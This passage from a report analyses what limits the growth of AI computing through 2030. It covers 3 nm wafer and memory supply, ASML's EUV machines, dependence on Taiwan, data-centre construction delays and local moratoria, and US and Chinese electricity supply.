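| TSMC, Tainan (Taiwan) | 3 nm wafers | First half of 2027 |
| TSMC, second Arizona factory | 3 nm wafers | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Memory makers' new lines | DRAM, including HBM | Second half of 2027, with substantial output in 2028 |
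| TSMC, another Tainan factory | 3 nm wafers | First half of 2028 |
| TSMC, second factory in Japan | 3 nm wafers | 2028 |
| GlobalFoundries, United States | Interposers for CoWoS | First half of 2028 |
| ASML, new Dutch campus | Chipmaking machines | First phase in 2029 |

TSMC can get some extra wafers sooner by converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. It also expects to more than double its 2 nm output in 2027, which will help phone makers move off the 3 nm lines.

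The chip industry was slow to start expanding after the AI boom began in late 2022. TSMC's yearly capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025. Chip companies have lived through many booms that ended with half-empty factories, so they expect less demand than their customers forecast. Patel argues that this caution adds up along the supply chain, because Nvidia orders a little less than AI labs want and its suppliers plan for even less.

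TSMC now has to catch up. By July 2026 its expected equipment needs for the period had reached 1.9 times its original estimate. Some of its tools, which used to arrive in three to six months, now take as long as eight. Chiam and colleagues say that a lack of space in cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where wafers are made, will also keep TSMC from meeting demand for two years.

### ASML's machines

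Manufacturers need ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to make chips of the 3 nm generation. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce light, then directs the light onto the wafer with extremely precise mirrors. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and assembles it again. A typical machine costs around $200 million.

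Patel estimates how many machines it takes to make a gigawatt of Rubin systems each year:

- The 55,000 3 nm wafers each need about 20 EUV exposures, for a total of 1.1 million.
- Another 6,000 wafers of 5 nm chips and 170,000 wafers of DRAM bring the total to about 2 million exposures.
- A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time can do about 590,000 exposures a year.

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds to 3.5. At $200 million each, 3.5 machines cost about $700 million, while a gigawatt of data centres costs about $50 billion.

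The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 75 wafers an hour. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* gives a rated speed of 195 wafers an hour for ASML's main current model, with upgrades to 230. At 195, a gigawatt would need only 1.3 machines. Factories probably can't reach the rated speed, because they often expose wafers for longer than in the rated conditions, but faster machines could still raise output considerably.

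ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to build at least 60 in 2026, according to Jacobs's *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*. It aims to build about 85 of its standard EUV model in 2027. Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026) reports that the company plans to build 110 in 2028 and may add about a dozen more. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 85 new machines used only for AI chips would let chipmakers produce 24 GW more of them a year.

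Chipmakers already have 250 to 300 EUV machines, enough for 71 to 86 GW of AI chips a year by Patel's figures. That is more than twice what HBM supply allows in 2026, but the same machines also make chips for phones, computers and ordinary servers. The supply of 3 nm wafers and memory therefore limits AI more today than the number of EUV machines does. The number of machines will matter more as AI takes a larger share of advanced chips, and Patel expects it to be the main limit by 2028 or 2029.

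ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that the company won't be able to meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Patel attributes much of the difficulty to suppliers such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors with a small, highly specialised workforce, but Fouquet says ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss, aren't the limiting factor. ASML is trying to assemble machines faster and is selling upgrades for those already in use.

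Companies could get around a shortage of EUV machines by making AI chips in older factories that use 7 nm technology and little or no EUV. Each chip would do less, so a model would have to run on more of them. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second within a chip, but at about one terabyte per second between neighbouring chips and more slowly between racks. Performance would therefore fall by more than the difference in arithmetic speed. Patel thinks companies might still do this if they became desperate enough for compute.

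### The concentration in Taiwan

TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for chips of the 5 nm generation and newer, and most of its factories are in Taiwan. Its Arizona site only partly reduces the dependence on Taiwan because, according to TecnoAndroid, TSMC still did all its advanced packaging there as of September 2026. Wafers made in Arizona had to be flown to Taiwan to be made into AI chips. High-bandwidth memory from South Korea must also be shipped to Taiwan. A blockade could therefore stop production without damaging any factory.

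If chip production in Taiwan stopped, data centres would keep running, and chips that had already left Taiwan would keep coming into service for several months. After that, the world's AI compute would almost stop growing. Companies had sold about 31 million H100e in total by mid-2026. If production had then stopped for a year, and sales would otherwise have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have gone without about 46 million H100e, more than all sales up to that point. Output would also take time to recover after production restarted, because new processor dies take about 16 weeks to become finished chips.

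Damage to the factories would last much longer. TSMC would need new buildings and new EUV machines. If half of the 250 to 300 machines in use were in Taiwan and had to be replaced, the replacements would take up all of ASML's production for about a year and a half at the rate planned for 2027. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but adapting a chip design to a different manufacturing process usually takes a year or more.

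Some packaging could move sooner. Amkor has already packaged H200s for Nvidia, and Intel has a competing technology, EMIB-T. Taiwanese analysts expect Intel's capacity to match 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Even the 2028 figure is less than half of TSMC's 2026 capacity.

TSMC is building more factories abroad, but it is still expanding at home. 周 counts 13 factories due to open in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six elsewhere (*台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*). Huawei would be less exposed to a disruption in Taiwan than American chip designers, because SMIC makes its processors in mainland China.

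## Data-centre construction as a limit

AI chips can't run until a data centre has space, power and cooling for them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the largest US sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power, though some of those times were forecasts. Companies usually finish the sites they have started, often months late. Sites they have only announced are much less certain to be built, and in 2026 American voters and governors began to block many of them.

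### From land to a running site

The work before construction can be the slowest part of building a data centre. According to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), the whole process can take more than four years from the purchase of the land. The developer must secure a source of power and get building permits, plus air permits if the site will generate its own electricity. The developer must also order equipment early, because most critical items take more than a year to arrive.

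Crews then clear the land, lay foundations and put up the shell, which consists of the steel frame, walls and roof. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI allows 150 days to fit out the interior, install racks of chips and connect the network. It sets a later date if the cooling or power equipment isn't there by then.

Large sites open in phases, so some chips run while crews are still working on other buildings. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the fastest large build. Construction began around February 2025, and by October the site had 239 MW of IT power. It reached 946 MW in June 2026 and 1,246 MW by the end of November. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 1,531 MW in February 2027, about two years after construction began.

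SpaceX's AI lab saved time by generating its own power on site and, at Colossus 1, by converting an existing warehouse. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports that 59 gas turbines powering Colossus 2 had no permits, which probably also saved time.

Other builders have sped up too. The analytics company SynMax used satellite images to follow 138 US projects due to open in 2025 (*Data Center Construction Trends*, 2026). The median project took five months less than in SynMax's earlier data, and big sites no longer took longer than small ones. SynMax attributes the change to standard designs and factory-made modules. The fastest project was one of Meta's, which put chips in large tents while the permanent buildings were unfinished. Its first structures went up eight weeks after land clearing began. Meta's 11 projects were slower than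 the industry average overall, so the tents probably explain that project's speed better than anything else about the company.

New developers tend to underestimate how long the later stages of construction take. In March 2025, DataOne planned to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up very quickly, but some equipment arrived late, and installing the power and cooling systems took much longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the job took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

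Experienced builders also miss dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that it expected to pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. Its later figures for IT power, multiplied by 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene and by 1.2 for the others, show how they did:

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power, late November 2026 | Approximate facility power | Passed 1 GW by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle (Indiana) | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1,240 MW | Late March 2026 |
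| SpaceX, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,740 MW | Mid-June 2026 |
| Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 636 MW | 760 MW | Not yet |
| Meta, Prometheus (Ohio) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 810 MW | Not yet |
| OpenAI's Stargate site, Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1,150 MW | Early November 2026 |

Three of the five made it, two to four months late. Fairwater Atlanta may simply be smaller than Epoch AI first thought, since Epoch had called the site a borderline case.

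### The largest single site

In September 2026, Colossus 2 had the most IT power of any AI data centre, at about 946 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle ahead in early November, but by the end of the month Epoch AI had Colossus 2 back in first place. Some of the sites that have held the record for computing power are:

| Date | Site | Computing power | IT power |
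|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100e | 139 MW |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 H100e | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 H100e | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 H100e | 910 MW |
| Mid-2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e | 946 MW |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.475 million H100e | 1,246 MW |

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for IT power has doubled more slowly, every ten months (90% range 8 to 13), because newer chips do more work per watt. Both trends are based on ten or fewer records.

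In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, because the bigger sites under construction wouldn't be far enough along. It projected that Google's Goodnight site would become the largest in October 2027 with 2 million H100e, followed by QTS Cedar Rapids in November with 3.5 million and Meta's Hyperion in January 2028 with 3.7 million.

Some of that already looks out of date. If Colossus 2 reaches 1,531 MW with its present computing power per megawatt, it will have about 1.8 million H100e, and Goodnight would be barely larger. Cedar Rapids seems to be behind schedule or smaller than Epoch AI thought. In the June projection, it had almost 1 million H100e by mid-November 2026, but it wasn't among the five largest sites at the end of that month. Hyperion is therefore the site most likely to set a clear new record.

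Hyperion is projected to have about 2,200 H100e per megawatt, nearly twice the figure for Colossus 2. The computing record could therefore return to its trend in early 2028, even though the sites due to set power records that year have only about half the power that the trend predicts. Epoch AI considers this shortfall weak evidence of a lasting slowdown in power growth. A lull in the growth of the largest site wouldn't stop the world's total from growing, since companies can build more sites of the same size.

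### Announced, under construction and running

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected more than 9 GW of capacity at seven US sites by 2029. In April 2026, only the Abilene site was running, with 0.6 GW. A headline about Stargate could give either the projected or the running capacity.

Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports that the United States has 65 GW of data centres in operation and 58 GW under construction. Both totals include some data centres that don't run AI. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counts a building as under construction once work begins on its foundations and steel.

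Figures for planned data-centre capacity are far larger and far less reliable than those for operating capacity. Developers in Texas had 7 GW operating in July 2026 and another 98.6 GW planned, according to Getlen's *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (2026). Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026) reported that by August, data centres and other large users had asked to connect 474 GW to the Texas grid, more than five times its record peak demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues had classed 311 GW of an earlier total of about 410 GW as phantom demand.

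The research firm Sightline Climate was the source of a widely repeated claim in 2026 that half of the year's new capacity would be late or cancelled. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports that Sightline counted 140 projects due that year, totalling 16 GW, and expected 30% to 50% to slip. Only 5 GW was under construction in February, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

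Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW, and that most of the supposedly late projects never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Their forecast of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by only about 1% in six months. SynMax's figures help explain the disagreement. Developers had said that nearly 600 US projects, with more than 30 GW, would open in 2026, and SynMax expected about 200 of them, with 10 GW, to do so. Most projects would therefore be late by their developers' announced dates, but forecasters who had already discounted those dates would see few delays.

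Some real delays remain after that discount. Another estimate from SynMax's data, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, is that about 40% of US sites due in 2026 could open more than three months late.

These figures suggest a rough way to discount announcements:

- **Under construction.** Count nearly all of the capacity, but add three to six months to the company's date.
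- **Not started, but well prepared.** Knuhtsen and colleagues look for at least two of three things: land, a definite source of power and approved permits. Equipment orders are another good sign. Builds typically take 12 to 18 months, so a site without foundations in December 2026 probably won't open before 2028.
- **Announced only.** Count a third at most, and only for later years. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of the 583 projects announced in 2025 were still in the stages before construction.

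Construction seems to be keeping up with chip production for now. US developers started building 38 GW of data-centre capacity in the 12 months to October 2026. Chip companies are on course to sell roughly 29 million H100e in 2026, which would need about 25 GW of IT power if they were all GB300s. If 78% of them go to the United States, and cooling and losses add 30%, the US share would need about 25 GW of new facility power. The comparison is loose, because some of the new buildings aren't for AI and chip sales will be higher by the time the buildings open.

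### Labour, cooling equipment and water

Skilled workers are scarce where several very large sites are being built at once. At Abilene, companies have paid inflated wages and provided housing on site. They can afford to because computing hardware makes up about $30 billion of the $44 billion that Epoch AI estimates a gigawatt of server power costs, and every month of delay leaves that hardware idle. Builders increasingly order prefabricated modules, which move much of the skilled work to factories.

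Cooling equipment can delay a building that looks finished. At the Nebius site, crews were still installing chillers for the second 25 MW in mid-December 2025, almost three months after the developer had said the building was nearly ready. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect one type of cooling equipment, which they don't name publicly, to become the next big bottleneck.

Water affects where companies can build more than how much they can build, because some cooling systems use very little. Microsoft says its new design uses only as much water as a restaurant. A badly managed site can still strain a local supply. Tom's Hardware describes one project that used 29 million gallons over 15 months before neighbours noticed low water pressure. That is about 64,000 gallons a day. A new ten-year ban in one part of Kansas applies at 100,000 gallons a day, well above that rate, according to The New Republic's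 *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

### Local opposition and moratoria

Residents object to data centres because of higher electricity bills, water use, noise, air pollution and secret negotiations. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) quotes an organiser who says companies choose marginalised and mostly Black communities for the sites. Black-led groups in Memphis had earlier challenged the pollution from xAI's data centre there. Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship in November, complained that data centres were "guzzling up all our water" while people had no say (Bickerton, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*, 2026). She wants a law against non-disclosure agreements.

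Developers and their supporters point to jobs and tax income. A review for Virginia's legislature attributed 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year in economic output to the industry, but also warned that the state's power demand could double within ten years. Some companies now offer to pay for the power equipment they need. OpenAI's Sam Altman says 38,000 ChatGPT queries use as much water as growing one almond. Even if he is right, a town worried about one very large site needs to know how much water the whole site would use.

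New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on new data centres on 14 July 2026. It covers sites above 50 MW and lasts up to a year, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). Texas matters much more for AI. In August its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid until the state had audited them. CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* reports that Hinojosa, who won the governor's race, has promised to go further and ban all approvals until the legislature passes new protections.

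On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). About half of the measures were in Ohio. Some were outright bans, which passed with 76% of the vote in Urbana and 77% in Hubbard, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Many others set a cap, typically 25 MW, or imposed a temporary pause. A 25 MW cap rules out any site as large as those in the record table. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

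### How much capacity has opposition stopped?

The available totals measure different things. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* gives the total for that quarter, and PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* gives its total for 2025. Two other trackers, Heatmap Pro and Relae, count only cancellations. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites Heatmap Pro, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites Relae.

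| Tracker | Period | Projects | Planned investment | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Not given | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Relae | Third quarter of 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled |
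| Heatmap Pro | Third quarter of 2026 | Not given | $130 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap Pro | First three quarters of 2026 | Not given | At least $260 billion | Cancelled |

Opposition has probably stopped between 9 GW and 30 GW of plans in 2026, compared with 58 GW under construction. Heatmap's $260 billion of announced investment would be about 9 GW at Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. It would be about 27 GW if the announced sums left out computing hardware, which makes up two-thirds of the cost. Heatmap's total also excludes the 40% of projects that don't disclose their investment.

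The lasting loss is smaller than the cancelled total, because some developers withdraw before a vote and build elsewhere. None of the trackers shows how much capacity has moved. Many cancelled projects also had no equipment on order and might never have gone ahead. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues argued that moratoria hardly mattered because they covered places with almost no projects. That was true of Maine, where developers planned less than 5 MW and the governor vetoed a ban, but it is no longer true nationally. Cleanview finds that nine states, which together have 41% of planned US capacity, now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause.

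Opposition can also delay a well-funded project. Oracle told investors in June that a Stargate campus in New Mexico would be ready for OpenAI in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to get its first power in 2029, after opponents objected to its permits and the state refused to let its gas pipeline cross public land. Outside the United States, the setbacks look more commercial. MEED reports that OpenAI halted Stargate sites in the United Kingdom and Norway, and that talks over payment guarantees delayed a $1 billion project in Kenya.

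The new moratoria should affect construction starts first. US developers started building 11.7 GW of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and 8.4 GW in the third, but then 4.6 GW in October alone, more than a third of it in three buildings. Most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction, so even strict moratoria would mainly reduce what opens from 2028.

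## Electricity as a limit

Data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so AI is not about to exhaust the supply. The hard part is getting hundreds of megawatts to one site within a year or two, because the power lines, transformers and turbines often take longer to put in place. Companies can shorten the wait by paying more for power, but only to a limited extent.

### Gigawatts and terawatt-hours

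Gigawatts measure how fast a site can use energy, while terawatt-hours (TWh) measure how much energy it uses over time. A site drawing a constant gigawatt uses 1 TWh in a thousand hours and 8.76 TWh in a year (8,760 hours).

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body based in Paris, put the capacity of all the world's data centres at about 120 GW, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reported. Running at full load for a year, they would use 1,051 TWh. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, they used about 485 TWh in 2025:

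485 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 55 GW on average

55 GW ÷ 120 GW ≈ 46% of capacity

The real share was somewhat higher, because the world had less than 120 GW in 2025. It is still low, partly because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually and often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. Large AI data centres run closer to their limit, at 60% to 80% by Epoch AI's estimate, so a gigawatt of AI capacity uses more energy than a gigawatt of ordinary capacity.

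### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA expects data centres to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The forecast assumes that governments follow their stated policies. Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026) explains that the agency's main input is the number of servers sold worldwide each year.

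The agency also uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites. Their capacity grew about tenfold in two years, to 17 GW in September 2026, and would reach about 50 GW if companies finished them all. Epoch AI's list is similar in size.

In April the IEA had forecast 950 TWh for 2030. Enlit, an energy trade publication, reports that this included 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres, three times their use in 2025. They therefore used about 155 TWh in 2025. Two simple extrapolations from that year's growth give totals well below and well above the IEA's:

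| Assumption | Electricity used by data centres in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Use rises by 70 TWh every year, as in 2025 | About 840 TWh |
| IEA, April 2026 | 950 TWh |
| IEA, November 2026 | About 1,000 TWh |
| AI-focused data centres keep growing 50% a year, as in 2025, and others grow as the IEA expects | About 1,660 TWh |

Some forecasters expect more. The Europe 2031 scenario implies about 370 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2031, which would use about 1,600 TWh a year even at half load.

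The biggest difference is how long shortages last. In its April forecast, the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to grow about 25% a year on average, half the 2025 rate, because chips and power equipment are scarce. It also lowered the near-term part of its high "lift-off" scenario for that reason, according to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the April report. The agency thinks growth could exceed its central forecast after 2030, once suppliers have expanded.

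The assumed load also makes a large difference. The November outlook adds 120 GW of capacity by 2030, of which about 90 GW is for AI. At half load, those 90 GW would use about 390 TWh a year, roughly the increase the IEA expects from AI. At 60% to 80% load, they would use 470 to 630 TWh.

Demand is also hard to predict because the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while people are moving to tasks that need far more. The IEA estimates that generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. S&P Global points out that data-centre companies can suspend their plans quickly, which could leave utilities with power plants and lines that nobody needs.

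### Why power takes years to arrive

Data centres account for less than 10% of the expected growth in the world's electricity demand to 2030, but about half of the growth in the United States this decade, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026). Data centres are also concentrated in a few places. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grid can now deliver at peak demand.

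The developer of a large site joins a queue to connect to the grid. The grid operator studies whether existing lines and power plants could supply the site at peak demand, and which upgrades the connection would require. Any new power plant the area needs has to go through a separate queue. Utilities and developers also have to order transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission lines and the site.

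*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, gives waiting times for most of these steps. The figure for transmission lines comes from the IEA and dates from 2025, and the rest date from the first half of 2026.

| What the site needs | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Connection for a new US power plant | About 5 years | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
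| Connection for a UK data centre | About 3 years in Scotland, 5 or more elsewhere | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| New transmission line in a rich country | 4 to 8 years | IEA |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years, sometimes 5 | *The IEA Weighs in*, Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large gas turbine | 2 to 3 years or more | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Large gas turbine | 5 years | *The IEA Weighs in* |

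Developers can wait for several of these at once, so the total delay can be shorter than the sum of the waits. In November the IEA said that the waits for transformers and turbines were still getting longer. The two turbine figures may differ because some buyers reserved places in the queue early. GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, has sold out through 2028.

Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 because many countries are using more electricity for reasons other than data centres, which weren't the direct cause of the rise. Turbine manufacturers are expanding existing factories but building few new ones. Transformer makers have trouble expanding because they build each large unit to order and lack skilled workers. The United States also has a transmission backlog. It built an average of 700 miles of new lines a year from 2017 to 2021, down from 2,000 miles a year in the previous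 five years.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW AI data centre in the United States that would be worth about $10 billion over twelve years. They then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Loss over the site's life |
|---|---|
| The site opens a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| The site loses typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
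| The site opens three months late | $178 million |

When full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the site earns nearly $200 million a month at first. Running at full power all year, it would use 876,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. At an illustrative price of $80 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost $70 million, or about eleven days' revenue at the initial rate.

A year's delay costs the owner of a site less than a year's revenue, because the owner still earns that money later and buys the chips only near the end of construction. The owner loses money by being paid later and by having money tied up in an unfinished building. An AI lab could lose more, since it might also have to postpone its next model.

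On these figures, power at twice the usual price is worth buying if it lets the site open at least ten months earlier. This result depends on demand staying strong. If chip rental prices fell, delays would cost less and the electricity bill would matter more. The model relies mostly on public data, and the researchers put more weight on the ranking of the costs than on the exact amounts.

### Ways round the queue

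A US developer can usually get its own on-site gas turbines or engines in one to two years, which can let a data centre open at least a year earlier. The electricity costs more than grid power in most places. The site also needs spare machines to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load, which in AI data centres can exceed half of the rated capacity within a second. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants must be 30% to 70% larger than the demand they serve, which means 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generators for a 1 GW data centre.

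Companies plan far more of these plants than they can build soon. By August 2026 they had planned about 180 GW of gas plants for US data centres, almost as much as the European Union's entire gas capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Portfolio reports that most will open only in the 2030s because turbines are late. Earlier totals were much lower. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) counted 47 GW of on-site gas projects in June, and *The IEA Weighs in* gives 70 GW for on-site power of all kinds, only 5.6 GW of it under construction.

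In April the IEA expected on-site gas plants to supply data centres with 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States. The AI chips the United States is likely to receive in 2026 alone would need about 25 GW. On-site gas can therefore help many projects, but it can't replace the grid. It also pollutes. One plant Google is building for a Texas data centre could emit more carbon dioxide a year than the city of San Francisco.

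Batteries can respond almost instantly, so they smooth out swings in an AI data centre's load and keep it running through short power cuts. They can also supply the site for a few hours when demand on the grid is highest. The IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. But batteries have to be charged, so they can't replace missing power plants or transmission lines.

**Nuclear power.** Reopening a closed reactor is faster than building one. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which its owner planned to reopen by 2028 for $1.6 billion. A data centre that uses that much power costs many times more. However, few closed reactors are in good enough condition to reopen. The restart projects at Three Mile Island, Palisades in Michigan and Duane Arnold in Iowa total only about 2.2 GW.

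Technology companies have also signed conditional agreements for 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. These reactors would be partly built in factories, and few if any will be running by 2030. The buyers can withdraw if the projects don't meet the conditions.

**Using less at peak times.** Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so a data centre that agrees to use less power in those hours may be able to connect before the operator finishes upgrading the lines. If the 100 MW site in the Carnegie example had to halve its load for 50 hours a year, it would lose about 0.3% of its yearly computing, worth roughly $7 million at its initial rate of revenue. Waiting another year for a full connection would cost $550 million.

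The site could avoid even that loss by using batteries or generators during the cuts. Without them, it would have to pause a training run or serve fewer users, and the grid operator would have to trust it to reduce its load when asked. Flexible connections also work only where the grid has spare capacity for most of the year.

### US rules for large users

In June 2025, Texas passed Senate Bill 6, which requires new users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for a grid study and disclose whether they have requested a similar connection elsewhere in the state. The disclosure is meant to expose duplicate requests, which make demand look much larger than it is. During an emergency, the grid operator can also cut power to those that connect after 2025. The governor went much further in August 2026 by freezing new connections.

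In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia, Ohio and all or part of eleven other states, to write clear rules for data centres built beside power plants. PJM must offer these data centres connections that limit how much power they can take from the grid or that let PJM interrupt their supply.

Portfolio reports that similar reforms in the regions with the longest queues favour credible applications, sites that bring their own power and users that can reduce their load. Even so, many developers wait years.

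Regulators also have to decide who pays for upgrades. If a data centre uses spare capacity, it helps pay the grid's fixed costs, which can lower other customers' bills. If it needs new power plants and lines, those customers may have to pay for part of them. The IEA hasn't yet found a clear relationship between data-centre growth and electricity prices.

### Power or chips?

Some people in the industry regard electricity as the tightest limit on AI compute. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it had too few buildings with power. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with power for a GPU would find customers "whatever the power costs".

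Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis disagrees. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of an interview with him, he expects the United States to add about 20 GW for AI in 2026 and says that increasing its power supply "will not be a problem". He argues that AI companies can afford to pay more for electricity. If cooling and losses add 30%, a GB300 system needs about 1.14 kilowatts of facility power for each H100e, which costs 9 cents an hour at $80 per megawatt-hour. OpenAI was paying roughly $2 per H100e-hour in 2025, so doubling the cost of electricity would have raised that price by less than 5%.

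AI companies can get scarce equipment such as turbines by outbidding utilities and factories. They can't do this with high-bandwidth memory, because AI chips already use nearly all of it, leaving few other buyers to outbid. Paying more also won't finish a transmission line in one year instead of six, and it may not persuade a county that has banned data centres to allow them.

The evidence suggests that chips were a tighter limit than power on the world's total AI computing power in 2026. If power were the tightest limit, unused chips would pile up and chipmakers would have trouble selling more. Instead, chip and memory makers couldn't keep up with orders, and US developers were starting more capacity than the country's share of new chips would need. By late 2025, CoreWeave was already earning money from new hardware within weeks of delivery. Individual companies can still run short of power,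 as Nadella's remark shows.

The IEA's outlook suggests that this could change. It expects AI data centres to add 90 GW of capacity by 2030, or about 22 GW a year, while the chips on course to be sold in 2026 would need about 33 GW of facility power worldwide. If chip production keeps growing and the agency is right about capacity, there won't be enough power to run all the new chips right away. But the forecast is quite possibly too low, because it assumes that the chip shortage will also hold back construction.

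Power is most likely to become the tighter limit from about 2028, when new memory and processor factories will be in production. Developers who order a large turbine or apply for a grid connection now may still be waiting then.

### Power in the United States and China

China generates much more electricity than the United States and is adding it faster. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it generated a third as much as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA* reports that China will account for almost half of the growth in the world's electricity demand to 2030.

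The world generated 32,402 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035*. The IEA expects demand to grow 3.6% a year, which is nearly 1,200 TWh a year at first. China would account for about half of that increase, or almost 600 TWh a year. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that US demand will grow close to 2% a year, more than twice the rate of the past decade. Because the United States uses a little over 4,000 TWh a year, this would add only 80 to 90 TWh a year.

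China therefore adds about as much electricity supply each year as all the world's data centres are expected to add in demand between 2025 and 2030. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, the 880,000 H100e that Huawei is likely to make in 2026 would need about 1.8 GW of IT power, or 2.4 GW with cooling and losses. Running all year at full load, they would use 21 TWh, less than 4% of one year's growth in China's electricity supply. Even if Huawei's production grew tenfold without any gain in efficiency, China would have enough power for it.

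The United States has the opposite problem. If its share of the chips sold in 2026 needs 25 GW and runs at 60% to 80% load, it will use 130 to 175 TWh a year, well above the average annual growth in total US consumption that the IEA forecast. Either many of those chips will go into use late, or US electricity use will grow faster than the agency expected.

In both the US and China, most of the extra power for AI will come from fossil fuels. By 2030, gas should supply about 60% of the electricity for US data centres, while coal supplies about half of that for AI data centres in China, according to TRT Haber. The American build-out therefore depends more on gas turbines, which are among the slowest equipment to get.

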